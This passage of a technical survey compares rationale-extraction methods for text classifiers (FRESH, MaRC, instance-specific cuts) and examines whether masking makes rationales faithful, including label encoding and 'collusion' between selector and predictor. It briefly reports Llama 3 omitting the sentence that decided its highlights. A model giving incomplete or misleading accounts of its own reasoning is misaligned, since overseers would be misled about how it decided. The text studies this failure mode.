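where $\hat{h}_j$ is 1 if an annotator marked sentence $j$. The datasets are FEVER (checking claims against an encyclopedia), MultiRC (judging answers to reading questions), film reviews, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Evidence Inference (results of medical trials). All scores are F1, and the last column is for a model that receives only human rationales, in training and at test time.

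| Dataset | Target share | Full text | No annotations | 25% annotated | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 10% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Without annotations, the restriction lowers performance by 0.4 to 7 points. Annotations recover most of the loss on FEVER and MultiRC but little of it on film reviews and Evidence Inference. On BoolQ, the table in Paranjape and colleagues' paper shows the model trained with annotations scoring 2.2 points below the full-text model and 1.8 below the model without annotations, although they count BoolQ among the datasets where annotations close the gap with the full text.

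The last column suggests that the models lose accuracy mainly by selecting the wrong sentences, rather than by reading less text. On FEVER and MultiRC, a model that receives only the sentences people marked does better than one that receives everything. The larger gaps on BoolQ and Evidence Inference are harder to interpret, because those documents are too long for BERT and the other models received a window chosen by word overlap. On Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of these windows contained the marked passage.

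### One model that explains itself

Brinner and Zarrieß (2024), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, give up the restriction on the predictor. A single transformer reads the full text and outputs both the class probabilities and a soft mask $m^c$ for each class $c$, so a text that belongs to two classes can have two rationales. To encourage long phrases, the model gives each word $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and lets words affect their neighbours at distance $d(i,j)$:

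$$m_j = \text{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)^2}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

For example, let "superb" have a weight of 4 and a width of 4, and let every other word have a weight of −1 and a width so small that it affects only itself. The mask is then 0.98 at "superb", 0.89 one word away, 0.62 two words away and 0.36 three words away. The rationale therefore becomes a phrase even though there is no penalty on breaks. Brinner and Zarrieß found such a penalty ineffective because raising it soon led models to select everything or nothing.

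The mask produces two altered texts by blending word vectors with an uninformative vector $b$:

$$x^c = m^c x + (1 - m^c)b, \qquad \bar{x}^c = (1 - m^c)x + m^c b$$

The same model $M$ classifies both. For a text whose correct class is $c$, the loss, apart from penalties on length and roughness, is

$$\text{CE}(M(x), y) + \text{CE}(M(x^c), y) + \max\big(0,\, M(\bar{x}^c)_c - \alpha\big)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss and $M(\bar{x}^c)_c$ is the probability of class $c$ without the rationale. The first term trains the classifier on the unaltered text. The other two train the masks, so that the rationale suffices for the correct class and the remaining words give it a probability of at most $\alpha$. That last requirement counteracts the tendency to stop after the first good reason. Because the masks are continuous, training needs no sampling.

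The classifier never has to learn from masked text, so Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy. However, the masks and the classifier share layers, so learning one can still affect the other. On film reviews, their model had an F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.965 for a standard classifier and 0.930 for a model like that of Lei and colleagues. On INAS, a set of 954 abstracts about invasive species, the published scores were 0.710, 0.748 and 0.675, in the same order. Brinner and Zarrieß attributed their model's deficit of 0.038 against the standard classifier to choosing models by the quality of their rationales and to large differences between training runs. Their revised paper (2025) reports 0.777, 0.776 and 0.753. The Lei-style model's score rose by 0.078 between versions, about twice the original deficit, so the INAS results cannot show whether self-training reduces accuracy.

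The method gives up the guarantee that unselected words had no part in the prediction. The classifier receives "slow" as input even if the mask omits it, and the mask is the model's learned estimate of which words matter. The mask therefore needs the same tests of faithfulness as an explanation computed after the prediction.

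## Turning relevance scores into short rationales

A rationale can come from any trained classifier, even one that wasn't trained to select words. The classifier can supply a relevance score for every word, and a simple rule can then keep only a few. Different rules turn the same scores into different rationales.

### Ways to cut the list

Suppose relevance propagation divides a score of 1.8 for the positive class among the ten words of the film review like this:

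| The | acting | is | superb | but | the | plot | is | very | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

A program can keep the *k* highest-scoring words, a fixed share of the text, every word scoring above a threshold, or the run of *k* consecutive words with the highest total score. It can also rank words by the absolute value of their scores.

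| Rule | Rationale | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top three words | is, superb, plot | 3.1 |
| Top 20% of the words | superb, plot | 2.8 |
| Relevance above 0.1 | acting, is, superb, plot | 3.3 |
| Best span of three words | acting is superb | 2.9 |
| Three largest, ignoring the sign | superb, very, slow | 1.1 |

Only the span reads like a reason. It keeps slightly less relevance than the top three words because it includes "acting" instead of "plot".

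The first four rationales each have more total relevance than the whole sentence because they leave out "but", "very" and "slow", which together contribute −1.6. If those three words had no relevance, the score would be 3.4 and all four rules would still pick the same words. The highlight therefore looks the same for a clear decision and a contested one. Arras and colleagues thought relevance propagation did well in their deletion tests because it separates supporting words from opposing ones, but these rules discard the information about opposing words. Ranking by size keeps "slow", but highlighting in one colour then makes "slow" look like support for the positive label.

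The number of words in a rationale also needs a justification. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out that a fixed *k* can exclude a word that scores almost as high as the last one included, or include words with very low scores. A fixed score threshold doesn't suit sentences of different lengths, because scores tend to be smaller in longer ones. In relevance propagation, for example, conservation means that more words share the same total. A suitable *k* also depends on the task. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), the annotated rationales average 3 tokens for film-review sentences, 9 for hate speech and 15 for judgements of grammar.

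Kamp and colleagues let the scores determine *k*. Their rule keeps a word if it scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the sentence's average. In the film review the average is 0.18, so the rule keeps "superb" and "plot" and drops "is", which is next to a higher-scoring word. They tested the rule on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The rule selected 4.5 tokens on average with one scoring method and 7.3 with another, while annotators had marked about 4. Compared with a fixed *k* of 4, it raised the agreement between gradient times input and other methods by only 0.02. The rule is mainly useful when there are no annotations to suggest a length.

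### FRESH: training a new classifier on the cuts

Cutting a text after classification does not restrict the classifier, which has already read the whole text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, add that restriction by training another classifier. Their method, FRESH, first uses an ordinary classifier trained on full texts to compute an importance score for every word. A rule then cuts each text to its *k* highest-scoring words or its highest-scoring span of *k* words. An extractor can optionally learn to imitate these cuts. Finally, a new classifier learns to predict the labels and only ever receives the cut texts. Arras and colleagues had earlier passed relevances to a second classifier, but they used them to weight words, not to remove them.

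Separate training avoids the noisy sampling that makes jointly trained selectors unstable. There is also no need to tune penalties on length and breaks, since the cutting rule fixes the length in advance. Jain and colleagues set it to the average length of human rationales, rounded to the nearest ten percent, or to 20% where no human rationales existed. They compared FRESH with BERT versions of the models by Lei and colleagues and by Bastings and colleagues, whose rationales they held to the same length at test time. The table gives macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, for the better of the two cuts. The Evidence Inference texts here are abstracts.

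| Dataset (share of words kept) | Full text | Lei-style | Bastings-style | FRESH, gradients | FRESH, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| AgNews (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

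With the better scoring method, FRESH scores within 0.01 of the full-text model on film reviews and MultiRC, and it beats the Lei-style model on every dataset except AgNews. On SST, where 20% of an average sentence is about three words, it scores 0.09 below the full-text model.

FRESH's advantage is partly that its scores vary less between runs. Over five random seeds on SST, FRESH with attention scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the Lei-style model scored between 0.47 and 0.84. The best Lei-style run therefore beat every FRESH run. The Bastings-style scores also look unusually low. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) tested that model with a recurrent network instead of BERT, and on Yelp reviews it lost about as much as FRESH did relative to full text. It scored 92.4 with 7.4% of the words, 3.6 points below the same kind of network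 on full text. The best FRESH model, which used BERT and 10% of the words, scored 94.0, 2.9 points below its full-text counterpart.

The optional extractor did not improve the results when trained only on the cuts. Adding human annotations to its training helped a little on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC.

Jain and colleagues also tried sharing one word budget across a whole dataset, so that texts with many high scores could keep more words. They report no significant difference from a fixed share per text. However, in their table, the shared budget scored significantly lower, by 0.013 to 0.043, in five of the ten comparisons that used spans.

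### The scoring method matters

Jain and colleagues tried only gradients and attention weights, although FRESH can use any method that scores words, including relevance propagation. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not try relevance propagation either, but one of their five scoring methods, DeepLIFT, is closely related to it. The table shows macro F1 for FRESH classifiers tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

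| Scoring method | SST (20%) | IMDB (2%) | Yelp (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 87.7 | 87.9 | 94.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 84.4 | 87.2 | 93.6 |
| Attention | 81.1 | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.8 | 59.7 | 71.9 |
| Gradient times input | 76.3 | 59.8 | 70.5 |
| Full text | 90.1 | 91.1 | 96.9 |

On IMDB, the classifier can be useful or not far above chance, depending on the scoring method. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) even reports a slight gain over the full text on Yelp with DeepLIFT, 97.1 against 96.9. These results are encouraging for relevance propagation but do not establish how well it would do. Gradient times input does badly here, but on BERT it differs greatly from relevance propagation with the special rules for attention and normalisation.

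### Whose decision the rationale explains

FRESH uses two classifiers, and its rationale explains the final one. Suppose the scoring model labels Dana Whitlock's review positive because of her name, but its attention weights are largest on "superb". The cut keeps "superb", and the final classifier predicts "positive" from that word. The highlight correctly shows the final classifier's input, but it gives the wrong reason for the scoring model's decision.

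Jain and colleagues say that the scores need not be faithful to the scoring model, because FRESH's guarantee concerns only which words the final classifier received. They also acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier used it. It is a separate question whether restricting the input is enough to make the rationale faithful even to the final classifier.

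In experiments by Chrysostomou and Aletras, DeepLIFT and gradient times input explained the original IMDB classifier almost equally well, but the words they selected were not equally useful for training a new one. Both methods scored 0.36 for sufficiency, which measures how well the selected words alone preserve the prediction. For comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls without those words, they scored 0.25 and 0.23. The FRESH classifiers trained on the words each method selected scored 87.2 for DeepLIFT and 59.8 for gradient times input. Part of this gap may be due to length, since the first two measures average over rationales of 2% to 50% of the text and FRESH used only 2%. Even so, a good FRESH score is evidence that the selected words predict the label, not that the original classifier relied on them.

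Anyone who needs to explain a classifier already in use therefore cannot simply apply FRESH, unless they are willing to replace that classifier.

### A different length and method for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, keep the original classifier and choose the cut separately for each text. They score the words with six methods, including DeepLIFT and LIME but not relevance propagation. For each method, the program masks the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum length. It does the same with spans. Each candidate rationale $R$ receives the value

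$$\delta(R) = \text{JSD}\big(M(x),\, M(x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the classifier's set of class probabilities for the full text and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the rationale. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The candidate with the largest value becomes the rationale.

Suppose the classifier gives the film review a probability of 0.77 for the positive class. If masking the top one, two and three words lowers this to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.33 respectively, the program keeps the top two words. Adding the third would make the rationale longer, and masking it would lower the probability less.

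Letting only the length vary shrank the average rationale from 20% of the text to about 16% on SST and AgNews and 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to about 7% on Evidence Inference. This saves less than one word per sentence on SST but can save around 20 tokens on MultiRC.

Choosing the scoring method, length and type of cut jointly gave the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness reached 0.69, compared with 0.47 for the best fixed settings. But sufficiency often fell. On Evidence Inference, it was 0.49, compared with 0.85 for the best fixed span.

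The gain in comprehensiveness is partly expected, because the program selects the rationale whose removal changes the output most, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and searches directly for word rankings that score well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Neither measure is independent evidence for a method that optimises it.

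Trying every rationale length took an average of 3.07 seconds per MultiRC text. Testing lengths in steps of 2% of the text reduced this to 0.51 seconds with little loss in measured quality.

### Optimising a mask for one text

MaRC, the method that Brinner and Zarrieß introduced in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, does not start from relevance scores at all. It searches for the mask itself, using a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. As in their later self-explaining classifier, the mask $m$ produces a text $x^c$ that retains the rationale for class $c$ and a text $\bar{x}^c$ that retains everything else, with padding tokens in place of what is removed. With $p_c$ for the classifier's probability of class $c$, the search minimises

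$$-\log p_c(x^c) + \log p_c(\bar{x}^c) + \alpha_\lambda \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2 - \alpha_\sigma \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

The first term falls as the rationale makes the class more probable, and the second falls as the remaining words make it less probable. The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the class's probability given the remaining words from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this term by 2.30, as much as the first term falls when the probability given the rationale rises from 0.1 to 1. The third term penalises length. With $\alpha_\lambda = 1$, as in the paper's text experiments, the penalty is 0.09 for a mask that averages 0.3 and 0.36 for one that averages 0.6.

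The last term smooths the mask by rewarding large widths $\sigma_i$, which spread a word's weight further to its neighbours. At a width of 2, a word passes 61% of its weight to the next word and 14% to the one after, compared with 78% and 37% at a width of 4. Neighbouring words therefore tend to enter or leave the rationale together, but the mask can still change sharply between "superb" and "but" if the other terms outweigh this one.

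Unlike the self-explaining classifier of Brinner and Zarrieß, MaRC has to run a new search for each text. This takes hundreds of forward passes and gradient evaluations, or two to three minutes per text with BERT. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take 33 to 50 hours. Relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass per text.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews in which annotators had marked rationales covering 31.4% of the words on average. In the table, word F1 measures the overlap between the selected words and the marked words. For span F1, a marked passage counts as found if the words it shares with a selected passage make up more than half of all the words in the two passages combined, with shared words counted once.

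| Method | Word F1 | Span F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the smoothness term | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.535 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.528 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | 0.728 |

MaRC's rationales agree best with the annotators'. Much of its lead on spans comes from the smoothness term, which makes the rationales look more like human ones but slightly lowers comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the output changes, was the only method to beat MaRC on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The comparison on text did not include relevance propagation.

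Every method in this test also received the correct label. To turn continuous scores into a selection, Brinner and Zarrieß used the human rationales for the other reviews to train a small regression model that predicted what share of each review to keep. Without such annotations, a user of MaRC would have to choose a cut-off in some other way.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, removed the first of these advantages by giving MaRC the predicted label, because the correct one is unavailable when a classifier is in use. They compared MaRC, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with the method that chooses a cut for each text, which they adapted to select several passages per case, each at least five tokens long. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, where higher is better for both. The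 text-specific cuts scored 0.28 and 0.62, and random selection scored 0.25 and 0.45.

The rationales differed in length, though, which can affect both measures. Namazov and colleagues therefore also removed equal shares of top-ranked tokens and retrained the classifier, assuming that better rankings would cause a larger drop in performance. In this test, the text-specific cuts did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did better than both.

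## Does hiding the other words make a rationale faithful?

Developers of rationale models often describe them as faithful by construction, because the predictor never receives the words outside the rationale. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this advantage "certification of exclusion", meaning that an unselected word cannot have contributed to the prediction. The argument has three steps:

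1. The predictor receives only the selected words.
2. The rest of the text can therefore affect the label only through the choice of those words.
3. The selected words therefore explain the decision.

Step 1 does not hold for models that apply the mask too late. Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 does not follow from step 2, because the choice of words can itself signal the label.

### Where the mask acts

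A selector built on BERT computes a vector for each token in context, so the vectors for selected words also carry information about unselected words. Handing these vectors straight to the predictor would be convenient, but it would pass on that information too. Suppose one number in each vector records sentiment, with 2 for "superb", −2 for "dreadful" and 0 for "the". If an attention layer updates the vector for "the" using a weight of 0.7 on "the" and 0.3 on the adjective, the sentiment number for "the" becomes 0.6 in a review with "superb" and −0.6 in a review with "dreadful". A predictor that receives only the vector for "the" can then classify both reviews correctly, even though the highlight shows only "the".

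The models of Lei and colleagues, Dai and Goebel, and Liu and colleagues avoid this leak by masking the predictor's raw input. FRESH avoids it by cutting the text down to the rationale before the final classifier receives it.

Even a correctly placed mask reveals the positions of the selected words if it replaces the other words with zeros. Deleting them instead hides the exact positions, but the predictor's input still shows which words the selector picked and how many.

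### A choice of words can signal the label

A selector could read a whole review, work out the label, and then pick "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. Most reviews contain both words. The predictor only has to learn this code for the pair to be as accurate as the selector alone. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument hold, but the rationale does not explain the label.

The usual training objective even favours such a code. With the penalties that Lei and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.0021 for keeping "acting is superb" in the ten-word film review and 0.0009 for keeping only the review's first word, "The". If both choices lead to the same prediction, "The" scores better on the training objective.

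In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than input features, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. The best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor then keeps at most one feature per input. In a ten-word text, the selector can keep any one word or none, which gives it eleven possible signals when two classes need only two. They also extend the argument to uncertain labels, where different masks can stand for different probabilities.

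In one of their experiments, a selector picked a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor trained with it reached 96.0% accuracy. They then gave the same pixels to a classifier trained on random subsets of pixels, which had no chance to learn the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers such cases. A rationale consists of the chosen positions $v$ and the words $a$ at those positions. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly the positions $v$ and 0 otherwise. Then

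$$P(y \mid \text{rationale} = (v, a)) = P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1)$$

The condition $x_v = a$ concerns only the words, and $E_v = 1$ adds the fact that the selector chose them. A selector encodes the label if this fact is informative, that is, if

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

for a set of rationales that occurs with positive probability. The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In the example with "the" and "a", about half of all reviews that contain "the" are positive, so the word alone gives a probability of 0.5. Once we also know that the selector picked it, the probability is 1.

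### Codes that look like reasons

A reader who sees "the" highlighted will at least be suspicious. Other codes use words that look like perfectly good reasons.

Puli and colleagues wrote reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In some of them, the closing sentence is instead an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Suppose half the reviews end with this instruction, each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a selector always picks the adjective that applies to the film. If we know only that the first adjective is positive, the film's review is positive with probability 0.75. If we also know that the selector picked the first adjective, the closing sentence must be the instruction to swap, and the probability rises to 1. The selector's choice reveals the content of the closing sentence without highlighting it. Puli and colleagues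 call this marginal encoding.

They found this omission in highlights that the language model Llama 3 produced for such reviews. Their prompt told the model to highlight every word on which it had based its selection. On more than 70% of the data, it highlighted the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence. No mask hid any words from Llama 3, so it is not a rationale model, but Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training with a length penalty favours the same omission. In their artificial datasets, one feature determined which of the others mattered, and three jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

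A selector can also predict the label first and then pick a word associated with that label. Puli and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who had a "terrible" day and found the film "not great". A selector may pick "terrible" because it is generally the stronger sign of a negative review, even though it describes the day.

Dana Whitlock's reviews could have the same problem. A selector could pick "superb" when her name appears under the review and "slow" when a stranger's does. The predictor would use "superb", and a reader would find the highlight convincing, but the decision would depend on the name.

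How misleading this is depends on what people take a highlight to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution distinguishes readers who expect a summary made with no answer in mind from readers who expect evidence for an answer already chosen. For Whitlock's review, "superb" is acceptable as evidence because it supports the label, but it is misleading as a summary because the selector chose it with the answer in mind. "The" is not acceptable as either. According to Holvoet's thesis *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025), Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale with a hidden code a Trojan explanation. Their examples include codes based on the position of the selected words, their number, or an arbitrary convention such as full stops for one class and commas for the other.

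Zheng, Booth and colleagues object in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2022) that the selector itself stays unexplained. According to Holvoet, they argue that people cannot interpret how the selector chooses words, so having a selector does not by itself make a model interpretable. The objection seems right for a selector as large as BERT, because hiding words from the predictor then only moves the opaque computation to an earlier stage.

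Puli and colleagues give a partial answer. They show that a rationale without encoding contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it, so the reader sees everything that both guided the selection and helps to predict the label. But such a rationale may have to be long. It would include the closing sentence in the reviews about days and films, and Whitlock's name next to "superb". A tight limit on length therefore makes it harder to include all the informative inputs, which is what would make the rationale trustworthy.

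### Encoding in trained text classifiers

The proofs concern the best possible solution, which training may never reach. Holvoet tested whether BERT models learn to encode labels in practice, using FEVER, a task where a model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The task requires the claim, and a BERT classifier trained on the documents alone reached a test accuracy of only 0.56.

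Holvoet then trained rationale models with an extra penalty for every selected word of the claim. The selectors stopped picking any of the claim, but the predictors still reached test accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78, depending on rationale length. The information about the claim must have reached them through the selectors' choice of other words. For comparison, Holvoet gave the same rationales to an independent classifier trained on full texts. The table shows the run with the best validation accuracy in each setting.

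| Training | Share of text kept | Share of claim selected | Accuracy of the model's own predictor | Accuracy of the independent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 93% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Penalty on the claim | 10% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Penalty on the claim | 20% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Holvoet measures unfaithfulness by the difference between the two accuracies, but a difference could also arise because a classifier trained on full texts performs poorly on fragments. The classifier trained without claims makes the evidence of unfaithfulness much stronger, because it shows that the documents contain too little information for an accuracy near 0.80.

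Some models learned a code in ordinary training, without being encouraged to. The share of the claim they selected ranged from 2% to 94%, depending on the random initialisation. Models that selected only 2% to 4% still had test accuracies of 0.75 to 0.77. Reading the rationales did not help Holvoet find the code. One rationale, for a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, mostly repeats "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia".

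As a remedy, Holvoet added a loss that keeps the predictor's scores close to those of an independent classifier on the same rationale. The average difference in accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for rationales of 10% and from 0.11 to 0.03 for rationales of 20%. Part of this drop is expected, because the loss targets nearly the same comparison as the measure. But the rationales also overlapped somewhat more with those of human annotators, which the loss did not directly reward.

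### Training the predictor on random selections

A code works only if the predictor learns it, so Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random masks, which keep each feature with a probability of 0.5 regardless of the input. Under such masks, "the" appears equally often with both labels and doesn't help predict the label. The selector then has to find features that are informative to this predictor. On the handwritten digits, their method reached an accuracy of 93.8%, and the separate classifier still reached 86.7% from the selected pixels. On the artificial datasets, the method always selected the feature that determined which others mattered.

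However, it does not prevent marginal encoding when the budget is too small. Puli and colleagues applied the method to images made of four patches, in which a colour determined whether the upper or lower animal set the label. The selector could pick only one patch, and for every image it picked the relevant animal instead of the colour. The reviews with two adjectives show why. The relevant adjective alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.75, while the closing sentence alone gives it 0.5. A selector restricted to one item therefore does best with the adjective, and its choice reveals what the closing sentence was.

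A classifier trained on random masks can also fail as a test for encoding. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) selected the words statistically most typical of the label a model had predicted. With ten tokens per film review, the test classifier had an accuracy of 83.7%, high enough for the selections to pass. The classifier is not wrong to use these words, since they are evidence about the label, but Hsia and colleagues chose them using nothing from the model except its predicted labels, so the words cannot show how the model reached those labels.

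### A second predictor for the leftover words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, look at what the selector leaves behind. They describe a selector that picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, and call such collusion between selector and predictor degeneration. Since the selected words contain no real evidence, all the evidence must still be in the rest of the text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is trained to help the ordinary predictor and to make the complement predictor fail. With $L_p$ and $L_c$ for the losses of the two predictors, the selector incurs the penalty

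$$\max(L_p - L_c + m,\; 0)$$

which is zero only if the complement predictor's loss exceeds the ordinary predictor's by at least the margin $m$.

Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and the selector encodes the class by picking "the" or "a". The ordinary predictor predicts the class from that word, with a loss of, say, 0.1. The complement predictor receives the rest of the review, which still contains "superb" or "dreadful", so its loss is also 0.1 and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector instead removes all the evidence, the complement predictor can do no better than chance between two classes. Its loss rises to 0.69, and the penalty falls to zero.

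Yu and colleagues tested this with two kinds of selector. One works like that of Lei and colleagues. The other first predicts the label from the full text and takes this prediction as an extra input, which improves accuracy but makes collusion easier. The table shows accuracies on beer reviews reduced to the sentences about appearance, and on sentences in which the model must name the relation between two marked entities. Rationales were about eight words long in the beer reviews and six in the relation task.

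| Model | Beer: rationale | Beer: leftover words | Relations: rationale | Relations: leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei-style selector | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Selector given a label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

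Without the complement predictor, the selector given a label has an accuracy on the beer reviews only 0.1 points below that of the full text, but another classifier reaches 85.8% using the words the selector left out. In a review that complained about a cloudy beer with lots of sediment, this selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no", while the version with the complement predictor chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". On full beer reviews, where annotators had marked the sentences about appearance, the complement predictor raised this selector's precision from 68.4% to 85.7% and lowered its accuracy by about one point.

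High accuracy on the leftover words does not prove collusion, because random selection also leaves a lot of evidence behind, as does a non-colluding selector that picks only one of two good reasons. Even with the complement predictor, a classifier could label 73.6% of the beer reviews correctly from the leftovers. People did worse than the classifier when Yu and colleagues showed them only the leftover words. They guessed the sentiment correctly in 58.0% of cases, compared with 63.5% for the Lei-style model.

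The complement predictor also fails to detect marginal encoding. In the reviews with two adjectives, a selector that picks the relevant adjective leaves out the irrelevant one and the closing sentence. Together, these contain no information about the label, so the complement predictor does no better than chance. The selector therefore incurs no penalty, although its rationale omits the sentence that determined which adjective it picked. Puli and colleagues proved the corresponding result for evaluations that predict the label from whatever an explanation leaves out.

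### Shortcuts in the data

Even a rationale without any code may be a shortcut, such as Dana Whitlock's name, because the training objective rewards selecting any words that predict the label. A complement predictor can make this worse, because it pushes the selector to include every predictive word, even shortcuts. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the task was to name the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans. Their model selected "loans", which they suspect happened to correlate with the label in that dataset.

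Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, try to exclude shortcuts by using data from several environments, such as reviews from different websites. A genuine reason should predict the label equally well in all of them, while the usefulness of a shortcut may vary. With $Z$ for the rationale, $E$ for the environment and $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$, the requirement is

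$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z)$$

To enforce it, they train two predictors on the rationale and give only one of them the text's environment as an extra input. The selector has to keep the loss of the predictor without this input low and close to that of the other predictor.

Suppose 90% of Whitlock's reviews on one website are positive and 50% on another, with equally many reviews on each. A predictor given only her name does best by assigning a probability of 0.7 to a positive label, for an average loss of 0.61. If it is also given the website, its average loss falls to 0.51. The gap of 0.10 counts against selecting the name. If 90% of reviews containing "superb" are positive on both websites, both predictors have a loss of 0.33 and the gap is zero.

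*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same framework to toxic language. The framework can only remove shortcuts that vary between the available environments. If Whitlock is equally generous on both websites, selecting her name leaves no gap. Invariance also doesn't prevent label encoding. The same selector and predictor handle every environment, so selecting "the" can signal a positive label in all of them.

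### Correlations that selection creates

Liu and colleagues ask what happens if the data contain no shortcuts at all. Their answer is that the selector can introduce one, even if it starts out with no useful knowledge of the label. Consider 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain both a full stop and a comma. Neither mark says anything about the label. An untrained selector picks one of the two marks from each review, and by an accident of its initial parameters it picks the full stop slightly more often from positive reviews:

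| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains a full stop | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Text contains a comma | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Selector picks the full stop | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Selector picks the comma | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The predictor sees only the selected marks, so it learns to give the positive class a probability of 0.6 for a full stop and 0.4 for a comma. For a positive review, the loss is then 0.51 if the selector picks the full stop and 0.92 if it picks the comma. Training therefore pushes the selector to pick full stops from positive reviews even more often, which strengthens the correlation that the predictor learns. Selection can thus make two variables dependent even when they are independent in the data. The pairs of rationales and labels come from $P(Y, Z \mid g)$, where $g$ is the particular selector, but earlier work treated them as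 samples from $P(Y, Z)$.

As evidence, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these arbitrary words reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% from the same words, so they contained little sentiment. However, the predictor's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews. If the selector had created a stable correlation, the accuracy should have carried over, because the same selector processes the new reviews too. The result may therefore mostly show that a predictor can memorise arbitrary fragments. This is a problem during joint training, but a different one from the mechanism in the table.

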